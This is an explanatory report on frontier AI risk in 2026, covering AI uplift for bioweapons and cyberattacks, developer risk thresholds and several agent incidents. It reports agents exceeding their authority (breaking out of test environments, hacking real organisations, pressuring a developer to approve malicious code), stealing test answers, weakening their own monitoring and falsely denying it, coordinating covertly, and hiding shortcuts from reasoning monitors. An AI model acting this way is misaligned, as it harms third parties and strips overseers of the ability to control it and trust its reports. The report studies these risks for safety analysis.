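After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

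The participants' experience fits the idea that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less confident in the models, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. The models also made mistakes that beginners would have difficulty noticing, often recommending the wrong materials for one of the core tasks.

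The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from AI in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is an even weaker guide to the present. Participants used older models until about the last two weeks, when they could use GPT-5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out more than a year later. The researchers also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. AI may help trained scientists more, because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, and CB-2 is about such people. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to AI with added tools, such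 as software that automates laboratory work.

The work in the trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be, because the laboratory was ready and stocked, the tasks were separate, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. But a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

Mowshowitz was fairly unworried by a 1.4-fold uplift because he expects AI to speed up nearly all intellectual work. He worries more about AI that lets people do things they previously had no reasonable way of doing. But a small change in a success rate can matter a great deal when it applies to millions of people.

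### From the laboratory to mass harm

Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, and making a pathogen is only part of carrying one out. The attacker also has to get materials, avoid the police and start an outbreak that spreads. Each of these steps can fail, but that does not rule out a successful attack.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to put numbers on it. Luca Righetti, who was later a senior author of the trial, considered attacks by individuals or very small groups. In simplified form, his model is:

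yearly chance of an epidemic = people able to attack × share who try that year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic

Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus and helped them plan an attack. On his estimates, the number of people able to attack would rise from about 89,000 to about 981,000. If roughly one in 20 million of them tried each year, and 20% of attempts started an epidemic, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would be about 1%, compared with his estimate of 0.15% without AI.

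Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are averages over a great many years with no attack and a rare year in which an attack kills perhaps millions of people. Righetti valued the increase at about $100 billion a year and judged that it would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the core tasks extends to a 2.6-fold increase in success. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would be a rise of just over ten percentage points, to about 17%. So even for the models of mid-2025, the trial could not quite rule out an effect as large as the one Righetti assumed. But its results did not make such an effect likely, and its tasks were easier than making a real pathogen.

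Righetti's inputs are very uncertain, especially the number of people who would try. His 90% range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000. The estimates are too rough to establish how large the risk is, but they make it hard to dismiss the risk just because its probability is small.

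Anthropic made a similar calculation for new weapons in its August Risk Report, which Mowshowitz discusses. It put the chance that a given hostile group would attempt such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then release the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the top of each range gives 1 in 500 for a single group. Anthropic treated an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate, which would correspond to about ten such groups.

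Mowshowitz thought these figures were too low. He pointed out that Anthropic itself considered it likely that some groups are already making attempts, and that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. He also thought Anthropic underrated the chance of an accidental release. His objection to the second figure, the chance of success, is the strongest, because a fixed figure doesn't account for the difference a better model would make.

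People outside the AI companies could also stop misuse from causing mass harm, for instance by screening orders for dangerous materials or catching outbreaks early. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, screening rules in the United States do not bind the whole private market, and outbreak detection there is too slow to start.

Biological weapons dominate the discussion because an infection can spread by itself. OpenAI's framework mentions that a new biological agent could kill millions, with few defences available. A chemical attack harms only the people the chemical reaches, which is why OpenAI gives priority to biological tests. Still, Anthropic thinks human extinction from a pathogen alone is implausible.

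### What autonomy adds

A model that only answers questions leaves the work to the person asking, and most people in the trial failed at that work. An agent can do some of it for them. When it works on a computer, it can also run a test, detect a mistake and try again, without relying on a beginner to notice the problem.

Agents can also replace accomplices, so a plot that once needed ten skilled people might need one person and several copies of a model. A smaller plot is harder to stop because fewer people might lose their nerve or go to the police. OpenAI's framework describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a threat at the High level, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, deceiving people where necessary.

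In biology, someone has to supply an AI agent with equipment and materials, and an agent without a laboratory can only give advice. This is why the second route to OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns a model connected to tools that can complete the whole process. Control over automated laboratories could therefore protect against misuse even after models have the knowledge to run them.

Long tasks also give developers more chances to notice misuse, since one question may look innocent when a week of connected requests would not. Anthropic argues that sustained use of a model raises the risk more than a single exchange does. Mowshowitz agrees that this is likely but adds that an attacker may be missing only one piece of information, which a single answer could supply. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch a novice who needs help at every stage than an expert who needs help once.

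### Cyberattacks

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself because the work happens on computers. It needs no laboratory, and it can practise on copies of its target's software. This removes many of the practical obstacles that could keep an agent with the necessary skills from carrying out an attack.

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest public evidence that models have the skill. (Astra was not the model that broke into Hugging Face.) In August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, a cautious standard that a model can meet because the tests are inconclusive. By September, it had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, given suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws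 in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance.

OpenAI released Astra to the public anyway, with stronger protections. OpenAI had planned to give its most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to people working on defence. By OpenAI's account, the first link of the chain holds for this model, so safety depends mainly on the second, which is whether the restrictions keep those abilities away from criminals.

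Criminals are already using weaker AI. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent software built for testing defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access that resellers were selling illegally. One such program was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

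The NCSC judged that AI had changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks, but that they exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier. He thought the danger was that people could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a scale "that was once unimaginable".

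The lack of new kinds of attack is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI set its High threshold for models that would lead to more attacks of existing kinds, which is roughly what the NCSC has seen. But more attacks could still cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Defenders can also use AI. Martin reports that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. In its framework, Google recommends less costly security for models with dangerous cyber skills, partly because automated defence could limit the harm.

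The autumn attacks also reflect the models that criminals could get, and the best models are more capable. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC's December statement is about what the strongest models can do, so it is compatible with the agency's statement a week earlier about what attackers were doing. If open models catch up, attackers will have those abilities too, and defenders have until then to fix the flaws.

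Cyber misuse is probably most likely to cause severe harm through attacks on essential services such as power and water. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief*, a November statement, that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

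## Accidents: whether agents could cause catastrophe without anyone intending it

Controls on who uses a model, and for what, do little to prevent accidents, because an agent can cause one while doing a seemingly harmless task for a well-meaning user or for its own developer.

### Errors, overreach and aims of its own

The word "accident" covers three things that people often treat as one. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up computer storage, and the agent destroys patient records.

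- Error: the agent mistakes the records for duplicates. It is trying to do what the hospital wants but has a fact wrong.
- Overreach: the agent knows that the records are off limits and deletes them anyway, because that is the quickest way to free up space.
- Aims of its own: the agent is pursuing something other than storage, such as staying in operation, and deletes the records to make room for a hidden copy of itself.

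The damage is the same in each case, but the way to prevent it differs. Correct information would have prevented the error but not the overreach. Cancelling the job would have prevented the overreach, because the agent would have had no further reason to touch the records. That would not have stopped an agent with aims of its own, which would have waited for another chance.

An agent that overreaches or pursues aims of its own is misaligned, while one that makes an honest error is not. Anthropic draws the line in about the same place in its August 2026 Risk Report. It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a "reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). This definition,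 which Mowshowitz quotes and mostly likes, covers scheming that leaves no visible trace but not sloppy code.

An agent that is merely careless when it starts a group of sub-agents or trains a new model may create a misaligned system by mistake, a point Mowshowitz relays from Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. They got out of a closed test environment to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

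OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the attack. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days.

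An unsigned explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, has data on 1,206 agents with some involvement in the incident. In at least 20 transcripts, an agent considered whether to take part in the attack, or in other cheating or hacking. Three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

This looks like overreach. Only 20 of the 1,206 agents, less than 2%, asked whether they should be attacking a company. Those 20 had not simply misread their instructions, but the rest may never have considered the question. Stealing the answers also served the task that OpenAI had set, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had an aim that would have continued after the test.

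Mowshowitz accepts that the break-in could count as intentional harm, but thinks most of the damage was incidental, including some corruption of OpenAI's training process. Anthropic's analysis of accidents concentrates on AI systems that do harm on purpose, and he argues that it would miss events like these. This is a fair criticism, because damage to safety research is just as harmful when the agent didn't intend it.

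### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

Several safety advocates told Nolan that the July models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. If the models had reached it, OpenAI's framework would have required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model seemed to fit the criteria. So did Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnson pointed out that the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he also gave the main reason for doubt, which is that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the agents may not have exploited any of the most serious kind.

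OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review. It evidently did not accept the critics' reading, because it did not rate any model Critical until Astra, several weeks later.

OpenAI's position is defensible on the framework's wording. One way to reach Critical is the ability to exploit flaws in many critical systems, which a break-in at one company doesn't demonstrate. The other is the ability to devise a new kind of attack given only a general goal, which more closely matches hundreds of agents organising their own attack on an outside company. OpenAI was supposed to use the framework to decide when to stop, but informed people could not agree on whether it applied even after the attack.

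### Agents that thought the target was imaginary

Anthropic searched its own records in response to the events at OpenAI. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake Claude was online and the targets were real.

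Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The other was motivated reasoning, which makes it harder to tell error from overreach. An agent that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is doing its job, so the incidents at first look like errors, mostly by humans. But an agent intent on finishing its task can convince itself of whatever would make finishing acceptable.

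Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. So incidents of this kind were very rare, but Anthropic took about seven months to learn of one.

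AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when testing it, so a configuration mistake can't explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case, in which the model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code.

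Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. The effects of better training should carry over to real work, but if the models behaved well only because they noticed the test, we can infer little about what they would do elsewhere.

### Medicare, and agents that weakened their own monitoring

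In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. A company that looks harder will also find more cases, so a long list may partly reflect good practice.

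Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are more unusual. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Reading too much into an instruction is an error or a mild form of overreach. The false denial is more worrying, because we would expect an agent with its own aims to conceal what it did. But models also give wrong accounts of their work for more ordinary reasons, and one false statement is weak evidence of a hidden aim. The other incidents here provide even less evidence of one.

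### The thresholds for misalignment and loss of control

The three main developers each describe a level at which they would start to worry about a model acting against them. OpenAI describes its level in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the AI system, it has broad access, and it has some capacity for subterfuge |
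| Google, stealth and situational awareness | The model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 2 | The model is broadly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
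| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 3 | The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping human control |

Anthropic's threshold includes heavy reliance and broad access, which depend on how people use a model, so a company could cross it by changing how it works with an existing model. Google's and OpenAI's thresholds are mostly about the model's abilities.

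Google's threshold is the most cautious in form, because doubt is enough to meet it. It is also a lower-level threshold, aimed at significant rather than severe harm. Google responds by periodically assessing the remaining risk, and can accept that risk if a model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially.

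All of these thresholds require an ability to deceive people or evade oversight, so none of them covers an honest error, however large. They may also not cover an agent that openly exceeds its authority. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their doubts in plain language, which an agent trying to evade monitoring would be unlikely to do. A model could therefore take part in a serious incident without reaching OpenAI's Tier 2.

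### Why developers look inside the company first

Google requires safeguards against misuse for external release but not for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders. This reasoning fails for misalignment, because an agent can overreach without a malicious user. Google's misalignment assessments therefore include high-risk internal uses. OpenAI's governance framework mainly covers models released externally, but it extends to internal ones in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

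Agents used inside a developer also have unusual opportunities to cause harm, because they may work on the company's code, its safety research or the data for its next model. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic wrote that staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. If such a model were misaligned, it could pass the misalignment on to later models. The most capable models may also never be released. In July 2026, Anthropic planned to use its most capable model, which it called Model 2, only internally.

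METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

Critics say OpenAI has not always applied its own internal safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework calls for protection against misalignment when a model with High cyber capability does large amounts of internal work. In February 2026, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had skipped this protection for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. Johnson told Nolan that the models in the July incident clearly could, since they had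 operated for days. OpenAI's earlier defence therefore does not cover these newer models.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

The most detailed public case that current models are safe in this respect is a chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood on 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the argument.

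Anthropic starts with eight pathways to catastrophe:

- doing safety research badly on purpose across the board, or sabotaging particular pieces of it
- hiding flaws in code that future misaligned models could use, or corrupting those models' training data
- escaping to outside computers, or running undetected on Anthropic's own
- undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

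It then sorts misalignment by whether there is already reason to think it exists, and by whether it is pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in some. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic's estimates, in words rather than numbers, are roughly these:

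| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

To address risks the table leaves out, Anthropic also argues that the eight pathways are a sufficient list and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

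Most of the argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Nobody has seen a model plotting, which is good evidence that none is plotting if models lack this ability, but very weak evidence if they have it. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence and lists the possibility that it has underestimated covert capabilities first among the limitations of its analysis.

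Anthropic makes a similar argument about catching a harmful model. The model would probably need several attempts, many of them would be monitored, and Anthropic would need to notice only one. If a monitor catches 30% of attempts, for example, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all fall in the same blind spot, the monitor is no more likely to catch one of ten attempts than to catch a single attempt.

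Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice that its test agents had unintended internet access in some 141,000 runs until it went looking. He also says the Risk Report discloses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. He rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment it didn't know about, because he thinks a company that missed something so widespread would be badly mistaken about its models in other ways too.

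His objection to the list of pathways is harder to answer. Specific defences against eight dangers are good evidence of safety against a ninth only if they weren't designed with the list in mind, but Anthropic wrote the list and then explained how it had dealt with each item.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned this in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read them. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do much of their planning in writing.

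### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. It said the individual claims still supported a rating of very low, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. For example, the Hugging Face incident had made it less confident that severe misalignment would arise only if someone trained a model to have it, and it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test of Mythos 5.

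Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating. He noted that it couldn't be below "low" because the total risk includes the risk from deliberate engineering, which Anthropic rated as low.

The incidents also weakened the outside support for the old rating. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use without major incidents. By August, that reason no longer applied to the newest models. It had also been weaker in March than it seemed, because the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 had already happened and Anthropic had not yet found it.

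On 20 October, METR published a review of the August chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

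A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument, but it can't check whether the monitors work as described or whether staff overlooked a bad transcript. METR had far more access for its separate review of the chapter on automated research, and it also judged the catastrophic risk there to be low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Reviewers of the misalignment case need that sort of access at least as much, because Anthropic's argument depends on what its staff have and haven't seen.

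### What models do when they may be in a test

Google reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, the model tried to game its grading.

This is good news, but less so if the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic looks for this awareness with tools that examine a model's internal workings. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information,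 nobody can tell how far to discount a good result.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which some agents covertly changed code and others mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling resembles a small version of a pathway that Anthropic identifies, in which an AI corrupts training data. It is also the best evidence so far that agents can act on preferences that nobody gave them. However, the researchers built high-stakes scenarios to look for such failures, so the results show that agents can behave this way but don't measure how often they do.

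Reading a model's written reasoning gets around part of the problem, as long as the reasoning is honest. Google found by accident that training can easily make it less honest. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning, and the model partly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

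Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It is also a problem for Anthropic's argument, which relies heavily on monitors being able to read the models' reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in the Risk Report that it had quite often exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure.

### Teams of agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds working together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks and investigated why teams can act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

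Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. This is encouraging because both measures are easy to adopt. The results also mean that a developer can't assume a team of agents is safe just because the developer has tested each one.

Diffusion of responsibility could help explain why none of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack warned a human, but that is a guess. Those agents had formed their own group, whereas somebody had set up the teams in the experiment to do a job. A group that forms on its own may have no one to appoint a safety lead.

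### Ordinary failures or the ingredients of a larger one

One can read the incidents of 2026 as ordinary software failures. The break-ins at Hugging Face and those involving Claude began in hacking tests, where developers had told agents to attack targets. Anthropic and AISI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards for their tests. Some of the agents got out because of faulty isolation, which engineers know how to fix. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. The damage was also far below what OpenAI defines as severe harm. Anthropic wrote that it had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own.

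These facts are a good reason not to treat the incidents as near misses for a global catastrophe. But unlike ordinary software, which stops when it meets an obstacle, these agents looked for a way around it. Together, the incidents also included most of what a larger accident would need. Agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, cooperated without permission and weakened monitoring, and developers took months to find out or to tell those affected. No single incident combined all of these with access to something vital.

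The evidence that agents overreach is much stronger than the evidence that they have aims of their own. Models from two leading developers have overreached repeatedly, and outside simulations. The evidence for independent aims comes mostly from simulations and one unexplained lie. This is somewhat reassuring, because overreach tends to end with the task and leaves traces that people can find. But an agent running part of a power grid or a hospital network could do severe harm without any hidden aim if it treated a safety rule as an obstacle.

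The likelihood of an accidental catastrophe depends largely on how much access people give agents. Better isolation can make hacking tests safer because an agent doesn't need the real internet for them. Isolation is less useful when an agent manages a power grid, because that agent has to be connected to the grid.

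## Why automated AI research is given a risk tier of its own

All three main developers set separate thresholds for an agent's ability to speed up AI research. An agent can do this without hurting anyone, breaking into anything or disobeying an instruction. The harm the developers have in mind would come later, for example from a model that helps someone build a weapon or one that people can't control.

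### What worries the developers

OpenAI's first framework put autonomy risks in a single category, Model Autonomy. In April 2025, the company split it into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The last of these is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and get the resources to keep running. Only self-improvement became a Tracked Category. OpenAI described the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". If new abilities appeared fast enough, the company's oversight would no longer catch new risks in time, including loss of control of the AI system.

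Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. In October 2024, it turned its original policy's threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for automated AI research. The company now says that such research alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly". A model that crosses this threshold may be harmless by itself, but the company should then expect models to reach the weapons thresholds sooner than planned.

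Google worries partly about theft. It writes that anyone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model that fully automates AI research could quickly reach abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. A thief could use the stolen model to develop one that can design weapons, instead of having to steal one.

Google also worries about what the model itself might do, because a model that can automate AI research might act without direction, and developers would probably use it in their own process for making and releasing AI (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

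In April 2026, Google merged its automated AI research domain with misalignment, previously a separate, exploratory domain. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, presumes that Google merged them because the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. This is an inference, but it fits the new structure. Google now has a lower threshold based on stealth, where it thinks misalignment risk may begin, and higher thresholds based on research ability, where it thinks that risk could become severe.

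Merging the two risks makes sense because a model that does most of a developer's research has many chances to sabotage it. But even a perfectly honest model could speed up research so much that nobody had time to prepare for the results, and monitoring it for deception would not prevent that.

### Self-improvement and OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI explains in only a few sentences why it tracks self-improvement, so we will check whether it meets each of the company's five criteria.

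OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal path from it to severe harm. Participants at CSET's July 2025 workshop discussed two such paths for AI self-improvement. In one, people understand and supervise less of the research as AI takes over more of it. In the other, faster progress leaves researchers, executives and governments less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond. The participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme outcome was, but broadly agreed that it was possible. Self-improvement is therefore plausible by OpenAI's definition, which requires only such a path.

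The hardest requirement for self-improvement to meet is that a risk be measurable. OpenAI wants evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A test can measure how well a model does research, but the potential for harm also depends on how much the model speeds up progress, which abilities result and whether anyone is ready for them. CSET found existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something people can check. OpenAI itself says the acceleration is hard to track.

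Self-improvement meets the severity criterion if it brings at least one other severe threat closer. OpenAI describes a biological attack that could kill millions of people, whereas the harm it describes for self-improvement is that oversight stops working. Whether thousands of people then die depends on what the faster research produces. If it leads to a model that can design a new pathogen two years before anyone expected one, the deaths would also belong to the biological category.

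A risk is net new only if nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. Companies could already speed up AI progress in 2021 by spending more on staff and chips, so only the rate of progress would be new. OpenAI's Critical threshold involves progress several times as fast as in 2024, sustained for months, and it is hard to see how a company could have achieved that just by hiring. A modest speed-up might not qualify as net new.

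The last criterion is that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. An acceleration that takes months isn't instantaneous, so self-improvement meets the criterion only if it is irremediable, and OpenAI says only that it is "potentially" irremediable. While the research stays inside one company, managers can stop it by switching off the computers. But nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied, or make competitors forget a cheaper training method. A model that had escaped its developer's control might be even harder to deal with. Self-improvement meets this criterion in the worst cases, but not when a company notices the acceleration and slows down in time.

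### Why long-range autonomy has no thresholds

OpenAI made long-range autonomy a Research Category because it considered the threat models too immature for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories get. The other Research Categories include autonomous replication, deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. Some abilities are in this group because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk.

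Long-range autonomy still affects what OpenAI does. If a model is at High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. One possible argument in that report is that the model can't carry out the harm by itself. As models become more autonomous, OpenAI can no longer use this argument and has to rely on others, such as good monitoring or evidence that the model shares human values.

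The decision follows partly from OpenAI's definition of the ability, which refers to carrying out a High-level threat, so the threat itself has to come from elsewhere. But self-improvement is also dangerous mainly because it affects other threats, and it is no easier to measure. METR's time horizons at least measure one part of autonomy, though they don't test whether an agent could carry out an attack or deceive people along the way.

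A better practical reason to treat the two differently is that preparing for very fast AI research requires large investments in security and safety research, which take time. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is meant to ensure that those investments are well under way before a model reaches Critical. Without it, the company might begin preparing only once its research was already speeding up.

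### The argument in four premises

The developers' reasons differ in emphasis, but they share an argument:

1. AI systems can do most AI research, or soon will.
2. This speeds up AI progress.
3. The speed outruns testing, safeguards and institutions.
4. The resulting harm is severe and hard to reverse.

Many employees of these companies accept something like this argument. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist and colleagues divide the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good way to address them. The first claim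 is a strong version of premise one. The second depends on the other three premises, where most of the disagreement lies.

### Whether AI can do most AI research

AI research includes engineering, such as writing code and fixing experiments that crash, and science, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas should get computing power. CSET arranges the tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top.

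AI already does a lot of the lowest-level work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

The main objection is that research requires judgement that AI still lacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or release a system. R&D World describes a preprint in which AI agents drafted research papers and reviewed them. Their reviews never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, but the agents "continued to pursue unpromising research directions". When outside reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

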